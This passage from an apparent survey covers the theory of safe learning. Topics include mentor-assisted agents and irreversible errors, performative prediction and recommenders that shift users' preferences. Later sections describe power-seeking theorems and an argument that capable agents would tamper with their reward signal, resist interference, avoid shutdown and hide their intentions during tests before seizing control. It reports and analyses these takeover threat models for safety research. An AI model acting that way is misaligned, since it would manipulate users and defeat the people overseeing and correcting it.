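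At any step, the agent can ask a mentor what action they would take in the present situation. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. The agent never observes these probabilities, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

Plaut and his co-authors want the agent to need the mentor on a smaller and smaller share of steps as runs get longer, and they want its total regret to approach zero. Total regret can't go down while an agent is working, so the second goal concerns the total for a whole run, which should fall as the planned length of the run increases. An agent that has to work for longer must therefore be more careful from the start.

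The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and his co-authors assume what they call local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between two situations. If the agent does in $x$ what the mentor recommended in $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times that distance. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is a reasonable guide to the other.

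Even being able to ask a mentor for help is not enough in general. The 2024 paper proves that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 1,000,000 steps, 20,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The wrong action then carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000. The agent has to guess in the at least 19,000 sections it never asks about, so it takes the wrong action on about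 475,000 steps. The risks add up to about 5.9, which leaves roughly a 0.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

Real mentors presumably follow more orderly rules than this. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. The VC dimension measures how hard a class is to learn. It is the size of the largest set of situations for which every combination of two actions is produced by some policy in the class. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some cutoff", the VC dimension is 1, because no cutoff makes a car brake for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer one. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero. If the Littlestone dimension,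 a stricter measure, is finite, the same result holds for any sequence of situations.

At each step, the algorithm draws a policy at random from the class, favouring those that agreed with the mentor in occasional spot checks. If the mentor has already chosen the action this policy recommends in a similar enough situation, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do, does it, and stores the answer.

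The spot checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how much risk each mistake adds. The following figures use the settings from the 2025 paper, assume that a single number can describe each situation, and leave out constants and logarithms. In a run of 1 million steps, the bound allows about 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.03. In a run of 100 million steps, it allows 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. The total is lower in the longer run because the limit on risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows.

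### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing very little, so a useful guarantee has to cover reward as well as catastrophes. The 2024 paper left open whether such a guarantee was possible in Markov decision processes without resets, and the 2025 paper proves that it is.

The proof compares the rewards of two runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses from then on. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts. The first is how much less reward the mentor would earn in the agent's states than in its own. The second is how much less reward the agent earns in its states than the mentor would earn there.

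A small difference in actions can lead to a different state, and the resulting loss of reward may last for the rest of the run. The reward regret is therefore at most $T+1$ times the bound on the total added risk of catastrophe. If that bound is 0.03 over 1,000,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 30,000 units of reward out of a possible 1,000,000. Over 100 million steps the bound is 0.01, so the maximum average loss per step is smaller. Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation contains an extra factor of $T$ for the same reason, but here the agent can offset it by asking for help before it enters unfamiliar states.

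Two papers from 2019 had obtained guarantees for agents with outside help, but only for a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues believe their guarantee is the first to cover infinitely many states. This matters because a self-driving car or a surgical robot never meets exactly the same situation twice.

### What the mentor theorems require

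The guarantee is that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is reckless. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost always safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. A doctor supervising a surgical robot might manage that, but a person overseeing thousands of fast decisions probably could not.

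The measure of similarity is harder to supply. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a system that compares X-ray spots by size will treat spots just below and just above 3 mm as alike, even though their risks are very different. The agent needs exact distances from the current situation to earlier ones, though it does not need to know $L$ or the full description of each situation. Plaut and colleagues liken this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. They also prove that without local generalization the task is impossible even for classes that are otherwise easy to learn.

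The algorithm needs a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. Foster and colleagues needed the same condition for imitation. In both settings, the condition can fail if the mentor reacts to something the agent's sensors miss.

The bounds also get much worse as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the 2025 bounds on regret and on questions both grow roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

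| Numbers describing a situation | Bound as a share of 1,000,000 steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so for a system that works directly from images the theorem guarantees almost nothing in any realistic time. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for infinite-state problems has the same exponent even though every mistake in those problems is recoverable, so irreversibility is not the cause. The figures are upper limits, and an agent that started with many of the mentor's past decisions might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

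### The danger of trying everything

Without a mentor, an agent has to explore by itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how dangerous this can be, even for an agent with a modest goal, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard is weak, because even an agent stuck in Hell, where no action can improve its reward, meets it.

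Yet any agent guaranteed to meet this standard will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent is one that no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause its own destruction. The theorem's one condition is that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever.

The proof depends on showing that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tries one sequence 50 times, always with poor results, and then gives it up for good. Its experience is also consistent with an environment in which the 51st attempt leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would never become optimal in that environment, so to meet the guarantee it must try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt, so it must make infinitely many. If one of these sequences carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has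 less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one such theoretical agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Its exploration becomes rarer with time but never stops. The theorem does not predict what will happen to any real system, because no agent in use has a guarantee for every computable environment and the theorem gives no date for the destruction. Incapacitation may also be harmless, as it is for a chess program that has no way to destroy itself. But the theorem shows that full exploration is the wrong goal wherever fatal mistakes remain possible.

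An agent can instead decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5 and the other earns either 1 or nothing. The second action has a one-in-four chance of earning 1 from the start, an even chance of never earning anything, and a one-in-four chance of starting to earn 1 at some later, unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still earns nothing, the chance that the action will never earn anything is then about 99%. Another attempt would lower the expected value to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops trying and may miss a better reward forever.

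Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor explore when it expects to learn a lot, and the probability that it does so falls to zero over time. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. It needs no measure of distance, but it has to weigh every computable environment against its experience, which no real computer can do in full.

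A less intrusive arrangement would let the agent explore and have the mentor veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger, but they doubt that mentors always can in complicated environments. A mentor might never take some disastrous series of actions simply because they are unfamiliar, and might fail to see the danger when the agent proposes them.

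### Constrained decision processes

Engineers more often rely on prior knowledge, usually in the form of a constrained Markov decision process. This adds a second score, the cost, to the usual model. The agent has to maximise its reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le b$$

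For a delivery robot, the reward might be the number of parcels delivered and the cost might be 1 for each collision. The designer sets the limit on collisions directly, so she does not have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. The agent cannot exceed that limit to deliver more parcels.

However, the limit applies to an average, so a robot allowed 0.01 collisions per run can collide once in every 100 runs and still satisfy it. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 100 runs is again about 63%. For errors that cannot be undone, the designer has to set the limit for the robot's whole working life.

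The agent also has to avoid violating the constraint while still learning what causes violations. According to Plaut and colleagues in the 2024 paper, the two closest results that achieve this assume that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe by some margin, periodically returns to a starting state, and observes the safety cost. Other methods assume that the agent knows in advance exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. These assumptions are strong, but often more realistic than assuming that a mentor is always available. A factory that already has a safe controller can let a learning agent start with that controller's behaviour and depart from it gradually.

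Another approach is to allow only actions that the agent can probably reverse. One common method for recognising these actions trains a model to tell whether a recording is running forwards or backwards. If the model can tell, the change was probably irreversible, as when a glass breaks. *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, the recording looks the same in both directions. The model therefore cannot distinguish an object at rest from one that the robot has lost for good.

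### The value of waiting

Economists had studied the same problem for one-time decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the development of natural land. They concluded that when a decision is irreversible, the future benefits are uncertain and more information will arrive later, waiting can be better than acting now, even if the delay has drawbacks. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year.

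Suppose an action will either gain 30 or lose 20, with equal chance. Its expected value is +5, so someone who has to decide immediately should act. Now suppose she can wait one period, learn which outcome it would be, and act only if it is a gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 × 0.9 = 13.5. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, calls the difference of 8.5 the quasi-option value, which is the gain from waiting compared with the best choice she could commit to now.

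If she could undo the action for free, she would act at once, keep the gain if things went well and reverse the action if they didn't. That would be worth 15, more than the 13.5 from waiting, so she would have no reason to wait. Acting at once is still better if undoing the action costs less than 3. At a cost of 3 the two choices are worth the same, and at any higher cost waiting is better.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, and that the concept remains poorly defined. The cost of restoring what was lost is a more useful measure. The OECD gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A new forest may grow back and look much like the old one but differ ecologically.

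Waiting helps only if it brings information. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent could wait forever and learn nothing, so it needs a mentor to ask. Like the news in the economists' example, the mentor's answer is valuable because it arrives before the agent makes an irreversible choice.

The original result applies when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. Later economists found cases outside those conditions in which the prospect of learning makes it best to commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that their critics had treated sufficient conditions as necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. Fisher was defending his own result, but the paper supports the reply with a modified version of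 one of the critics' examples.

There is less evidence about how large the benefit of waiting is. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Warming continues while governments wait for better climate science before paying to cut emissions. In the numerical example, acting immediately is better if waiting one period does more than 8.5 worth of damage.

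## Theory of systems that influence the people and data they are judged by

The bounds on imitation and on irreversible errors measure an agent against something it cannot change, such as an expert's choices or a mentor's judgement. Many deployed systems influence the standard they are judged by, like the recommender that changes its viewers' tastes. The simplest theory of such systems covers ordinary predictors that developers periodically retrain.

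### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast can still exist. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the reply with a graph of the outcome against the forecast that causes it, with both between 0 and 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it produces.

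Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and his co-authors let the source depend on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define a model, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about itself:

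$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a case and $\ell$ is the loss, or penalty, for the model's prediction on it. The model appears twice in the formula because it both makes the prediction and affects the case.

For example, a bank forecasts how many of every thousand borrowers will default. It charges more interest when the forecast is higher, and the extra interest pushes some borrowers into default. Suppose the number of defaults is, on average, 10 plus 0.5 times the forecast. The bank trains its first model on records from before it used forecasts, so the model predicts 10. When the bank acts on this forecast, an average of 15 borrowers default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15, and the average rises to 17.5. The table also shows what happens if the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 0.5.

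| Times retrained | Forecast (effect 0.5) | Outcome | Forecast (effect 1.2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 20.0 | 321 | 396 |

With an effect of 0.5, the forecast settles at 20, where it is right on average and retraining doesn't change it. By then it has also doubled the number of defaults. The bank's accuracy figures would look excellent, and the bank could detect the rise in defaults only from its records from before the first forecast.

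With an effect of 1.2, each correction to the forecast adds more defaults than it accounts for, so the forecast is always too low. In the formula, forecast and outcome agree at −50, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value. In practice, defaults would stop growing when the bank ran out of borrowers who could default.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

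$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared error on a single number, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1. The bank's forecast therefore settles when the effect is 0.5 and diverges when it is 1.2.

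The theorem needs all its conditions. If the loss rises in a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, however weak the model's influence is. Retraining can also fail to settle if people respond suddenly to a change in the model's predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts congestion there and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts light traffic. If the app retrains each day on the previous day's traffic, it will alternate between the two forecasts and be wrong every day.

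The theorem does not directly cover neural networks, because their loss usually has many local minima instead of the shape of a single smooth bowl. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its weights. This assumption is more natural because a borrower reacts to the interest rate she is offered and never sees the weights.

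The basic theory also assumes that people react to each new model as if it were the first, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out. In this respect it is closer to a bandit problem than to a Markov decision process. Representing a user who was worn out by last year's model would require one of the extensions that add a state.

### Learning and steering

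A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. They show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. For example, the chance might be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%.

A forecast of 75% is stable, because it produces a 75% chance of heads. Its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 83%, which produces a chance of only about 77% and so overstates it by more than 6 percentage points. Its average squared error is still lower, about 0.183, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

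Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. If $\varphi$ is the current model and $\theta$ a proposed new one, then

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \left[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\right]$$

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss from shifting the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. On data from the 75% forecast, the 83% forecast has a slightly higher error, 0.194, than the 75% forecast. It has the lower error only after it is deployed and changes the coin's bias.

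A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal is hard because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, she has to know what data every alternative model would produce, and she can't learn that from the present model's data. When a model's influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together, so the distinction matters most for systems with a lot of influence.

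A forecast's influence on outcomes also affects tests before release. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies cases in which the forecast has a linear effect on the outcome, as at the bank. If a new model's forecasts differ from the old one's by 20, and each one-unit change in the forecast shifts the outcome by 0.5, outcomes will shift by 10 after deployment. A test on records made under the old model would miss this shift.

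### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo returns to Morgenstern's question. He proves that a forecaster can make calibrated predictions however people react, provided the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features they are based on. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance happen. They can also be calibrated within many subgroups at once.

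The proof uses algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the outcome to make the forecaster wrong. An algorithm that stays calibrated against such an opponent will also stay calibrated when people react to its forecasts. The final predictor picks at random among the rules that the algorithm used as it ran. This method doesn't need to assume that people respond smoothly to forecasts, which matters because institutions often act on cutoffs. For instance, some schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level.

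Perdomo then shows that this guarantee may be of little use. In his example, an event happens with a probability 1 percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts are uninformative, and her squared error of 0.25 is the worst possible in this setting. Someone who always forecasts 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and have a squared error of 0.01.

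Always forecasting 100% would be equally accurate, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a loan default, the two policies have very different effects on borrowers, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The proof shows that such cases exist, not how common they are. Still, a developer who rewards only accuracy hasn't specified which way the system should influence people.

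Hospitals face both versions of this problem. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast a model that predicts death with one that predicts readmission. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the first model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, the patient may die and the forecast will look correct. If the second model prompts follow-up care that keeps a patient out of hospital, its forecast will look wrong. Accuracy after deployment can therefore be a misleading measure of whether a model helps patients.

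### Learners that find an incentive nobody gave them

In these examples the predictor changes its data as a side effect. Training might also favour a system because it changes its data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive for such behaviour is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough training and capacity, and pursued if the learner actually does it. A short-sighted learner may never respond to an incentive that is present, and the paper investigates what makes it start.

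In the first of two very small tests, a predictor guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the right guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The higher guess adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later. A learner fails the test if it makes this trade.

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting loses 0.5. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should consider only the current round and defect.

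Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and his co-authors also tried adding population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. With this addition, learners in large populations often failed. Each one still learned only from its immediate score, but the selection step favoured those whose earlier behaviour had made their present situation easier.

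Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, failed even without selection. With its discount factor again set to 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so when it cooperates, it tends to be receiving the reward for having cooperated before. Its estimates credit that reward to the present move. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore does not guarantee that a learner will behave as if it ignores future rewards.

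The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones, and they came back more or less often depending on whether they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base also shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When compared at equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones only above 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker learners did not exploit the opportunity to influence users.

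Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so it cannot show how much real recommenders change their users. It does show that changing the training method can change how a system gets its score without changing the score. They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. A company that tries several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is arguably running a similar selection by hand.

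### Preferences that an agent can change

When an agent looks ahead, its best plan can include influencing the people or data it is judged by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on a person's current preferences, beliefs and moods, which the agent's actions can change.

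The main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system shows him none, it earns 0. The next table compares this with the restrain-or-push service, where pushing earned 3 once and 1 per step afterwards, and restraint earned 2 per step.

| Steps that count | Gain from influencing Bob | Gain from pushing the user at the first step |
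|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | −1 |
| 10 | +800 | −8 |

A longer horizon gives the system an incentive to influence Bob and removes its incentive to push the user. Bob's resistance lowers the system's reward only once, while the benefit lasts as long as he keeps his new tastes. Pushing the user raises reward at first and lowers it later. Clickbait similarly wins a click today but loses the reader's trust afterwards. According to Carroll et al., avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

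They prove a general version of Bob's case. Suppose there are only two possible sets of preferences and the agent can permanently switch a person from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward is even slightly higher after the switch, then every optimal policy includes the switch when the horizon is long enough. For example, if switching someone reduces total reward by 1,000 but then adds 0.1 per step, the switch produces a net gain after 10,000 steps.

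A longer horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible, because an agent trained over five steps cannot learn a scheme that takes twenty. A short horizon therefore removes some incentives, and researchers have experimented with using short horizons for this purpose. But the agent can still learn kinds of influence that increase reward immediately, and its training may leave out the later losses of reward that would have discouraged them.

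One alternative is to score everything by a person's original preferences, but this can lock people into them. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers, the policy that scores best by his original preferences is to turn him back into one. This approach can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek wants to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition keeps him writing poetry even though he rates every step at −10.

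Scoring by final preferences is worse, because it rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where the rater judges an answer after reading it, so flattery or a confident tone can raise the score. Each of the eight standards the researchers examined either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many cases the agent could do nothing.

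Influencing people is not always bad, since tutors and therapists exist to change people. Carroll and his co-authors point out that the mathematics often cannot distinguish good influence from bad. If the story about Bob were instead about a student who dislikes a subject until she has learned some of it, the numbers could stay the same, and many people would approve of the influence.

### Why optimal policies keep options open

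Bob's system influences one person's tastes, but the more alarming arguments concern agents that would seek control over their surroundings whatever their goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about when this happens in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent can choose between being switched off, which is permanent, and going to a hallway with three doors. Behind each door is a room that it can never leave once it enters. Each of these four outcomes earns a different reward per step, and the agent has a very long horizon, so what it earns on the way hardly matters. If being off earns the most, the agent should let itself be switched off. Otherwise it should enter the hallway.

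The four rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to being off in 6 of them and to a room behind a door in the other 18. The optimal policy therefore avoids being switched off in three quarters of the assignments, although none of them rewards survival. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%. If the agent looked only one step ahead, it would compare being off with standing in the hallway, and neither would have an advantage.

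The general theorem works in the same way. If the options available after one action include a copy of everything available after another, plus more, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as good when the agent looks far enough ahead. Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state $s$ as the average return that an optimal agent could get from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

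The average is over reward functions $R$, and the fraction in front, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, converts total reward into reward per step. If each reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, and the hallway has a power of 0.75, which is the average value of the largest of three rewards.

"Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers don't choose reward functions at random. A developer who wants an agent to accept being switched off can choose one from the minority. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. The theorem is better evidence that safe behaviour needs deliberate design than that any given system will seek power.

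### The argument about long-term planning agents

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more specific argument, using the example of a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to work out from experience what produces reward. Reward may depend on the number on the box, as the designers intended, or on the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit the agent's experience equally well, because the two numbers are always the same in ordinary operation.

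An agent could find out which explanation is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it normally earns a reward of 0.6 per step and gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the camera explanation is right, it can then earn 1 per step, a gain of 0.4. With 1,000 steps to go, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives that explanation a probability of more than 0.15%. With 10 steps to go, the probability has to exceed 15%, and with one step to go the test is never worthwhile. As with Bob, a one-time loss brings a lasting benefit.

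If the test succeeds, the agent has an incentive to keep the card in place, even though people have reason to remove it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the agent would then have an incentive to prevent interference. No precaution would make its reward perfectly secure, so it could always use more energy and materials, which people also need, to make the reward slightly more secure. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would probably cause a catastrophe.

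This is an argument from stated assumptions, not a theorem. It assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and plans rationally under uncertainty. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the intended explanation, and that testing the alternative takes few resources. Finally, it assumes that intervening is physically possible and that the agent can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it. The conclusion depends heavily on this last assumption, because without it an engineer would repair the broken reward signal.

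*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) adds that tests may not reveal the danger. Suppose an agent would gain 1,000 by seizing control and lose 100 if it tried and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In a secure laboratory the chance is close to zero, so the agent does its assigned work and looks just like a harmless one. A test that offered a real chance of success would itself be dangerous. The paper therefore proposes prohibiting sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

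The reasoning applies to an agent that can tell a test from deployment, or at least correctly judges its chances of success in both. A less capable agent might make an attempt too early and be detected, so tests remain useful during development. They become less informative as agents get better at judging when an attempt would work, and nobody can say in advance how good an agent must be before tests stop being informative.

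### Do trained agents pursue reward?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that these results do not require agents to be optimal, which no real agent is. They depend instead on whether changing the target can redirect the procedure that produces the behaviour. If a training method could lead an agent to any of the four end states in the earlier example, depending on the reward the developer sets, then three of the four targets still lie beyond the hallway, even if the method is clumsy and the agent mediocre. However, the result is a count over possible targets, so a developer who sets the reward well can still direct the agent to the one that does not.

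Krakovna and Kramár (2023) try to close that gap in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, so a developer does not fully choose which one an agent ends up with. The paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Under some simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. This only partly answers the point about careful targeting, because training that included shutdown choices would rule out many of the troublesome goals, and a real network may not have learned a single, well-defined goal.

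Turner (2022) raises a deeper objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In many training methods, reward makes whatever the agent just did more or less likely in future, and the agent need not represent the reward at all, let alone want it. An agent that never covers the camera during training is never reinforced for covering it, just as a person who has never taken heroin can know that it would be pleasant without craving it. On this view, an agent trained to deliver parcels may end up caring about parcels, or about nothing in particular.

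How far this answers Cohen, Hutter and Osborne depends on how the agent works. Their argument concerns agents that learn a model of what produces reward and then plan to maximize it, so reward is their goal by construction. The argument applies much less directly when reward only reinforces a system's habits, as it usually does when developers train language models with reinforcement learning. Even in those systems, training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a policy that aims at the score itself will do at least as well as an honest one wherever the two policies differ and the agent has a chance to learn the difference.

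Krueger's small tests partly support both sides. The ordinary learners had an incentive to change their own inputs but almost never acted on it, as one would expect from Turner's objection. Under selection, the same kind of learner began to act on that incentive, although no individual learner had any representation of the future. The training process therefore matters as much as the reward function in judging whether an agent will come to influence its own score. A developer would want to know whether her system had a chance to affect its score during training, and over what period she compared the candidates before choosing one to keep.

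## What past records and simulations can show before deployment

Before a policy acts on anyone, a developer's main evidence of how it will behave comes from records of earlier decisions and from running the policy in a simulation. Both provide less information about a system that acts than about one that only predicts.

### Why a held-out test set is not enough

To test a predictive model, a developer sets some records aside during training and later counts how often the model predicts them correctly. If the records are X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, each one includes the correct answer whatever the model predicts.

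Records of decisions show only what followed the actions that people took. If a doctor gave a high dose and the new policy would have given a low one, the record does not show how the patient would have responded to the low dose or what states it would have led to. Likewise, if the restrain-or-push service has always restrained, its records contain no worn-out users, and collecting more such records would not help.

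Estimating how a new policy would perform from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation. The most direct method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi_1$ the new one, the weight of a record with $H$ steps is

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to take the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The developer multiplies each record's return by its weight and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average across many sets of records.

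Suppose past decision makers chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always picks the same action in a given state. Each fraction is then 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice and 0 if it doesn't. A single mismatch makes the whole weight 0, so only records that match the new policy at every step count.

| Steps | Share of records that match | Records needed for 100 matches, on average |
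|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 200 |
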